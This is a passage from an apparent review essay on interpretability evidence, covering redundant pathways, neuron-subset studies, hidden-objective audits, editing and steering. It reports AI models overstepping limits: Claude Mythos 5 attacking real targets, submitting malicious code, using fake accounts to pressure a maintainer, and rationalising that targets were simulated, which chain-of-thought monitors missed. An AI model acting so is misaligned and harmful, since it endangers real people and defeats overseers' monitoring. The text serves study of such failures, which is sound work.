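approve = invoice matches an order OR invoice contains a certain code

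If none of the 3,000 invoices contains the code, sufficiency and necessity tests on them give the same results whether or not the second pathway exists.

Overdetermination makes the second pathway hard to find even when it is active. Suppose some test invoices contain the code but also match an order, so both pathways approve them. Removing the code pathway changes no decisions, and a researcher who removes parts one at a time will conclude that it does nothing. Removing the matching pathway exposes it, because the invoices with the code are still approved. With three sufficient pathways, the researcher would have to remove two at once to expose the third. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples, and a pathway may involve many more than three components.

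One example can show that a harmless mechanism exists, but researchers have to account for the whole network to show that no harmful one does. A compact proof does this in principle, because it allows for the worst case in every part that the explanation leaves out. An unexplained code pathway would lower the guarantee even if no test had activated it. Full accounts are more realistic for toy networks, and perhaps for models with mostly zero weights, than for the models people use. Some hidden behaviours can be undetectable in principle by any feasible test.

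A search that finds nothing can still be worth something if its detection rate is known. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and their method finds such mechanisms 80% of the time without false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

The 80% detection rate is hard to establish. Researchers can estimate it from audits that search for a planted flaw, but a flaw that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find. Without a detection rate, researchers who find nothing can't tell how much to change the 10%.

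### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already use some internal evidence when they assess a model for release. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic had a reason to trust the model's perfect behavioural score less because of the effect of steering against test awareness. Developers can use internal evidence in this way without a full explanation of the model.

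In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on four arguments, which concern earlier models, training processes designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely", but together they can support a stronger conclusion, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken the evidence from both earlier and current models.

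For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like the code pathway, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is absent. This claim fits the evidence better because it can also rest on monitoring and on limits to what the model can do.

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, repeats this rating and attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Behavioural evidence, rather than evidence about the models' internals, therefore prompted the change. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

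People in the field disagree about how far developers could eventually rely on internal evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that interpretability should act as an independent check on alignment, much as a test set checks a model on data it wasn't trained on, and he set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Neel Nanda argued the following month that interpretability is not on course to detect deception reliably enough for developers to depend on it alone. Current tools miss part of what happens inside a model, so failing to find deception is only weak evidence that there is none. Nanda would use interpretability as one safeguard among several. The two positions are compatible for now, because a check can be valuable before it is reliable enough for developers to base a release decision on it.

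### What each view permits

A realist can trust a model on a new input if there is good evidence of what its mechanism is and that the same mechanism handles that input. Rai and colleagues' results make the second condition harder to establish, because a small change to the task may bring in another mechanism. A complete account of the model, which is the realist's ideal, would also support claims that the model lacks a given mechanism, but such accounts are currently available only for very small networks.

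According to one argument, any network can be read as running any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. A perfect score on tested inputs is then no reason for confidence about others. If researchers restrict the map and fix it before they see new inputs, success on those inputs is some evidence about others of the same kind. Compact proofs largely avoid this problem because their guarantees come from the network's actual weights, and an alignment map that worked as a giant lookup table would not shorten the proof.

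Someone who reports a class of explanations can rely on a prediction if it follows from every explanation in the class. For the invoice model, the class includes an explanation with a code pathway and one without. Both lead to the same predictions for ordinary invoices, so it is reasonable to trust those predictions, but a claim that no harmful pathway exists needs an extra assumption. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions, and point to transportability, the study, within causal inference, of when a result from one setting holds in another.

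A pragmatist would trust the model as far as varied tests support, and let an explanation add to that trust only where it has improved predictions on new data. For the invoice model, this means trying unusual invoices, measuring how often the search method finds planted pathways, and limiting how much the model can pay without a person's approval, a safeguard that works even if every explanation is wrong.

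## Diagnosis: finding the cause of a particular failure

A failure being diagnosed has already happened in one particular way, and researchers can repeat the run exactly. The realist's belief in one real mechanism is therefore most plausible in diagnosis. Even so, "Why did the model do that?" can mean three different things.

Suppose the invoice model pays a fraudulent invoice. The accountant asks what caused this payment. The manager asks what usually causes wrong payments, because there may be more of them. The developer asks what in training caused the fault. The answers can differ. The model may have paid this invoice because the invoice included the number of a cancelled order, even though the secret code causes most wrong payments. The code may have its effect only because every training invoice that contained it happened to be genuine.

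The evidence needed also differs. To explain one payment, a researcher reruns it with one thing changed. This answers a question at the counterfactual level that Joshi and colleagues describe in *Position*. To explain wrong payments in general, the researcher has to make the change on many of them. Neither experiment reveals the source in training. Finding that source requires the training data, saved copies of the model from earlier in training, or a second model trained without the suspected cause.

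### When two causes are each enough

Suppose the fraudulent invoice quotes a cancelled order and also contains the code. Let A be 1 if the order pathway approves the invoice and B be 1 if the code pathway does. The model pays if A OR B is 1, and here both are.

Switching off either pathway alone changes nothing, but switching off both stops the payment. An ablation that changes nothing therefore shows only that the output did not depend on the ablated part while everything else could still operate, not that the part is irrelevant.

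A model with a backup pathway gives the same results. Suppose B now switches on only if the code is present and A is off. In the normal run A is 1 and B is 0, so only A contributes to the output.

| Change to the run | Payment, two active pathways | Payment, one pathway and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A off | 1 | 1 |
| B off | 1 | 1 |
| A and B off | 0 | 0 |
| A off, B fixed at its value in the normal run | **1** | **0** |

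Only the last test distinguishes the two models. Fixing B at its normal value prevents a backup from switching on but doesn't turn off a pathway that is already active. GPT-2's backup heads, which compensate after ablation, are closer to the right-hand column. In a large network, if a researcher fixes every other component at its normal value, the test captures only A's direct effect on the output and misses any effect A has through later components.

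Philosophers call the cause of one particular event its actual cause, and they disagree about cases like these. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. Neither pathway passes this test for the invoice with two active pathways, so neither counts as a cause of the payment. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2005 that allows other parts of the situation to be changed before the test is applied. With B off, the payment depends on A, so A counts as a cause, and so does B by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 version only allows other parts to be held at their actual values, so A and B together are the cause, and each is part of it. A alone is the cause in the backup case under both definitions.

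For someone repairing the model, a complete list of the sufficient pathways matters more than the choice of definition. "The order pathway caused the payment" is true under the 2005 definition, but if the company repairs only that pathway, the model will pay the same invoice again.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support a diagnosis by altering a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire studied a riddle about *The Lion King* that the language model Qwen3-32B answered with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. The chosen group therefore affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are needed or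 whether removing some other group would have the same effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The measure was the correct answer's logit minus an alternative's.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons mainly by how much the correct city's lead over the other fell when each neuron was set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The individual effects added up almost exactly to the combined effect, and zeroing the same neurons cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual checks, these neurons looked like part of how the model recalls capitals.

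Yavuz then gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on throughout this task. That signal is unlikely to explain why the model gets one capital right and another wrong. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because most random neurons don't carry such a signal.

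The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the full question. An answer "flips" if the intermediate name overtakes the right answer.

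| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer | 10 of 11 questions | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Patching 12 random neurons flipped it | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

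These neurons were much more specific to their question than those in the first study. Patching them typically reduced the lead by 150% to 190% on their own question, where anything above 100% is a flip, but by less than 20% on the other two-step questions. Some of the effect came from disruption alone, since patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question, which contain nothing about Simba, typically removed 85% to 92% of the lead.

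Changing either of the separate subsets changes the answer, so "Scar" depended on both. This differs from the OR case, where switching off either pathway changed nothing. The simple test for an actual cause therefore finds too many causes here and none in the invoice example.

The subsets also don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose patching any one of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2 logits, patching any five neurons flips the answer, and the 12 neurons contain two groups of five with no neurons in common. If the lead is 4 logits, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs.

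Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Among the 28 questions that flipped, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 where the model's lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. This link with confidence is exploratory, since Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, and the more confident answers also came from different questions. But we should expect some link of this kind, because the effects were close to additive in all three models.

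The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters. "Smallest subset" means the smallest subset of the 12 chosen neurons, and the selection favoured neurons that have an effect on their own. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token and identified the separate subsets from the logits, without checking what text the model would then generate.

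Small models often answer a two-step question with the intermediate name, such as giving "Denmark" as the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz's patches produce this kind of error, but only on questions that the model normally gets right, so the natural errors could arise elsewhere in the network. A researcher could test this by checking whether correcting the same neurons on questions the model gets wrong makes it answer correctly.

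### Audits with a known answer

We can measure how often a diagnostic method succeeds only by testing it on failures whose cause we already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created such a failure in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Chatbots usually learn in part from a reward model, a second network that scores their responses. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal its aim. The language model also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

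Four teams, who knew nothing about this training, investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. With an SAE, an auditor can look up which features are active during a suspicious response, then read the training text that activates them most. But a direct search of the data can turn up the same text. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the contest does not show how much the internal tools contributed.

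Anthropic later gave the same kind of task to an AI agent. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent found the cause in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when another procedure pooled the findings of many investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more directly. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess it. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that use only prompts and responses, especially those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests did not improve the agent's diagnoses. Success also varied greatly with the training method.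 Behaviours learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from example conversations.

None of these audits required auditors to identify a unique circuit. A correct diagnosis of Anthropic's model was that it did whatever it had learned reward models favour, and that it had learned this from certain documents. The auditors could check both claims without knowing which attention heads were involved. SAE features differ between training runs, but this does little harm when auditors use a feature only to decide where to look and confirm what they find with other evidence. This supports the pragmatist, but planted flaws are tidier than natural ones. They have a single known source, and auditors in such a contest have good reason to expect a flaw.

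### The July 2026 cyber tests

In July 2026, an incident occurred that let investigators study a failure nobody had planted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

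The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, called the maintainer a "persona". This suggested a simple diagnosis, that Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the scenario:

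1. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code, and took the summary of earlier work that it relies on during long tasks.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

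With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when it continued the task, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked or prepared to attack in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction greatly reduced attacks, which the added facts had not done, but the researchers did not report testing the instruction without the 16 additions.

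So the attacks in the replays did not depend on the mistake. As with switching off one invoice pathway, this null result does not prove that the mistake played no part in July, because the false description and the pursuit of the task might each have been enough. The replays also began late in the attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on both investigations, says that attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. The 16 facts might have had more effect at an earlier point.

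Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", which favours whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file called CLAUDE.md as a sign of a simulation, though many human developers use such files to give instructions to an AI coding assistant. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

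They also suggest that the model's safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Either account would explain why the model's answers didn't match its actions, and both could be true. The accounts differ on whether the model registered during the attack that the maintainer was real and disregarded it, or never used that information.

### What internal evidence added

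Activations might help decide between these possibilities, but Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the model's behaviour, its chain of thought and its answers to questions. They acknowledge that the last two come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify.

Anthropic did use internal evidence when it investigated other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cyber evaluations. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, while repeatedly describing the environment as a simulation in its chain of thought. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

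Most of the evidence for this change came from behavioural tests. In replays, making the environment look more real had little effect on Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, so the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly. The analysis of activations only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

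Replays also showed that similar failures can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified a company as real but attacked it because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, and in that run the conclusion seems to explain why it stopped. But when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so the explanation of that one run was a poor guide to what the model generally does.

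Internal evidence could be more valuable in cases like these than its small contribution so far suggests. Anthropic found that chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An investigator who has only that text could make the same mistake. A classifier trained on the activations might detect a representation of "this is real", but only an intervention could show whether the model was using it.

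### Why newer models attack less

To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Among the newer Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

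It is also necessary to diagnose why a model does not attack. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but when it held back, the reasons in its chain of thought were mostly practical obstacles. The newer Claude models' stated reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. This suggests that GPT-5.5 might attack if it were easier, which its score alone would not show.

The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the falling attack rates, but they imply different behaviour in real use.

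Anthropic already measures models' internal awareness of being tested. The online post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scores it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found that internal awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made, up from 32% for Opus 5. But according to cheema, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic suppressed test awareness in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Doing the same in AISI's scenarios would address the question directly, provided that steering in random directions served as a comparison.

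It is still unknown what in training caused the biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not it was sound, but they had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic, which had that information, found no single root cause. It saw biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, but the rate did not rise as training went on. This is evidence against the simplest version of Järviniemi and colleagues' hypothesis, in which the rewards steadily strengthen the habit.

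Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to this stage reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The exercises may explain part of the improvement in newer models, but this result doesn't show that a lack of them caused the problem in Mythos 5. A direct test would be to retrain the model without a suspected part of its training, but the investigation had not narrowed the search to any one part.

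## Intervention: changing behaviour when several mechanisms can produce it

After diagnosing a failure, a developer usually tries to stop it from happening again. When several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, preventing it requires knowing more about the model than causing it does.

Suppose a behaviour occurs exactly when every component in at least one of these sets is working:

- {1, 2}
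- {3, 4}
- {2, 5}

A developer can switch the behaviour on by getting any one set working, but to switch it off they have to remove at least one component from every set. Removing components 2 and 3 switches it off, but removing 1 and 3 does not, because 2 and 5 can still produce the behaviour together.

A developer who had found only {1, 2} and {3, 4} would expect to switch the behaviour off by disabling any of four pairs: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. The two pairs without component 2 would fail because they leave {2, 5} intact. Someone trying to switch the behaviour on could ignore {2, 5}.

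The example assumes that the behaviour occurs if and only if a sufficient set is intact. In real networks, however, some components suppress a behaviour, some change what they do when others fail, and most behaviours vary in degree.

### Compensation after a cut

One real case is the Backup Name Movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main Name Mover Heads lowered the logit gap of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

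Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a known pathway first. They then score every other head:

growth = effect of removing the head once the known pathway is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the five-component example, removing component 2 changes nothing in the intact network but stops the behaviour if component 3 has already been removed. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup component from an irrelevant one.

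In GPT-2 small, their score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the score depends on which pathway is missing, not just on the amount of damage.

One round of this search may not be enough. After 3 is removed, the example network still works without either 1 or 5, so the score would miss both. In GPT-2, adding the heads that Gong and colleagues found reduced a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained unexplained.

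*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of compensation.

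The two responses call for different interventions. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the logit gap and an opposing one subtracts 1, for a gap of 2. If the opposing component stops contributing when the main one is removed, the gap drops to 0 and the developer has nothing more to remove. If a backup component becomes active instead and adds 1.5, the developer has to find and remove it too.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition explains the whole phenomenon. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons, where a strength λ of 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component supported the right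 verdict:

support = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ is the component's response to the signal. If γ is negative, the component supports the verdict more as the signal gets weaker. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven had a negative γ.

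A straight line is evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold. But each line is an average over many prompts, so a component that switched on at a different signal strength for each prompt could still produce a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues also selected components whose weights favour words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may not hold elsewhere. Some of their components went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. As the signal weakened and then reversed, one neuron in Llama 3 8B went from lowering the right verdict's lead by 0.10 to raising it by 0.25. A developer trying to remove the behaviour would have to deal with such a neuron whether or not it counts as a backup.

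Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both responses on IOI by splitting up the effect of damage:

loss at the output = contribution removed − reduced opposition − extra support from other parts − effect of rescaling

The last term covers a step near the output that rescales the residual stream. When the ten most important heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Reduced opposition supplied 0.32 of this, and other components supplied 0.51. The 0.51 is a net change across these other components, so it doesn't show how many of them were dormant before the ablation.

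Compensation became weaker as models grew. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct support from Pythia-410M, the rest of the model compensated for the entire loss. In Pythia-12B, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered. A second family of models showed the same trend. Opposition is normally worth about 25% of the logit gap in the smaller Pythia model and 5% in the larger one, so a reduction in opposition can offset more of the loss in the smaller model. If this holds for other tasks, removing a mechanism will be more effective in large models, and an ablation that changes nothing in them will be better evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

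### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits succeed most often when made at the place where a mechanism runs. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers makes "Seattle" likely again, those layers carry information about the fact.

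Next, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, changing the weights of one MLP at a time. Editing a fact worked no better at the layers where tracing had located it. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

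ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This only partly accounts for the result. When other editing methods and goals were included, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer can then override information from another. This is less surprising given the asymmetry between on and off, because inserting a new answer means switching something on, and that takes only one place that can produce the answer. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, but they measured success by how far the right answer's probability fell. That measure would rate an edit that left the fact in place and suppressed it later as highly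 as one that removed it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used tests that can detect such leftovers. They edited three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to change their answers about which sport an athlete plays. In one version, they trained only the components that causal tracing or similar methods had identified. In another, they trained only the MLPs that look up the sport when the model processes the athlete's name. They found these MLPs by checking at which layers a simple classifier could begin to predict the sport from the activations.

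Both versions could change the answer to the original question. When Guo and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question instead, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more often than the other methods did, by a margin of more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

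Classifiers could still predict the original sport from the early layers of the traced models with almost perfect accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests, since Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers with a similar classifier. The relearning result is also limited to one task. When they changed every athlete in a sport, all the methods did about equally well on most measures. For a broader set of facts, relearning failed whichever components they had edited.

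The results are compatible. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't show where an edit will change an answer most effectively. Guo and colleagues found that knowing where a fact enters the computation can help make the change last. This supports both the realist's interest in how a model normally works and the pragmatist's demand for a test of whether that knowledge helps.

Causal tracing can give unstable results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it located the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but a method whose results vary this much could not reliably guide an edit to a single layer.

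Methods for locating facts in a model may agree with each other and still be poor guides to where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested three such methods on two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The methods agreed closely in both models. In LLaDA, the layers they identified were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. These figures compare layers overall, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing helps with an individual fact, so the LLaDA result doesn't contradict theirs.

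### Unlearning with a known location

Ordinary models come with no record of where they store a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made models that had such a record. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, with email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and training on that group's details could change only those weights.

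They then tried several methods of unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The strongest ordinary method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the weights to change. But SimNPO's changes were barely concentrated in the right weights, scoring 0.515 for location, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The informed method scored 0.915.

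The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's details, then tried 200 times to extract each supposedly forgotten email address. Models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses. Those treated with SimNPO leaked more, and those treated with either of two methods designed to locate the knowledge first leaked many more. But for phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO and the informed method were equally resistant to extraction.

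This is better evidence than that from earlier studies, because the correct location is known without relying on another interpretability method. But the informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Running one objective with and without the correct location would show how much the location contributes. Ordinary training may also spread a fact over many more weights, leaving no small region for an informed method to target.

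### Do many steering vectors do the same thing?

To steer a model, a developer adds α times a vector v to its activations h while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that one can never tell from behaviour which vector is the right one.

Their proof treats the effect of a small change as linear:

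new logits ≈ old logits + αJv

J is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each activation. If a vector u has no effect on any logit, then Ju = 0. It follows that J(v + u) = Jv, so adding v + u to the activations gives the same logits as adding v. The vectors u for which Ju = 0 make up the null space of J. For example, if the third of three activations has no effect on the logits, adding (1, 2, 0) gives the same logits as adding (1, 2, 5).

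The algebra is correct, but it matters only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. A language model has many more logits than activations in a layer, so this isn't guaranteed. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and u has to be in its null space for every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space makes up 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B. By their own formula, the figures should be 98.6% and 93.2%. The published figures match a calculation that uses 1,000 dimensions for both models instead of the actual 4,096 and 2,048. More importantly, they counted the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts instead of measuring J. If they took one activation vector from each prompt, as their setup implies, they could have found at most 199 such directions in any model, so the large "null space" would be partly a product of the small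 sample. They acknowledge that they have not checked whether it matches the null space of J.

In their main experiment, they steered both models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, using either v or v plus a random vector at right angles to v. Classifiers scored the resulting text. The average difference in scores was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

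This is hard to interpret because the paper omits two numbers. The first is the length of v. The added vector had a length of 1, so if v had a length of 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and similar behaviour would be unsurprising. The second is the effect size for steered text compared with unsteered text. If v hardly changed a trait, v plus almost any other vector would seem equivalent to v.

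One of their results adds to this second worry. They used different methods to find two sentiment vectors for Llama, which point about 123 degrees apart but gave similar sentiment scores. They conclude that very different vectors can have the same effect, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

An appendix does use added vectors as long as v. It reports how far the next-token logits moved when v was added, and how much further they moved when the vector at right angles was added as well:

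| Trait | Qwen, adding v | Qwen, further change | Llama, adding v | Llama, further change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

In Qwen, the further changes are about as large as the effect of steering itself. They would be close to zero if the additions lay in the null space.

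Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moves the logits even more, but the replacement removes v's effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are orthogonal, the distance for formality in Llama should be √(119.1² + 64.4²) ≈ 135. The measured distance was 136.6, so the comparison is no evidence of a null space.

The experiments are therefore compatible with the claim that several vectors can produce the same trait score while changing the rest of the output in different ways, but they don't show that most directions are interchangeable. Joshi and colleagues propose that steering needs only the region belonging to a concept, which would allow for this variety. A developer would still have to choose the vector with the fewest unwanted effects.

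Steering also tends to require adding very large vectors. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, and it cancelled more when that layer wrote more strongly. Later layers might partly cancel a steering vector in the same way. If so, a developer would have to scale up the vector, which would also scale up any part that later layers didn't cancel.

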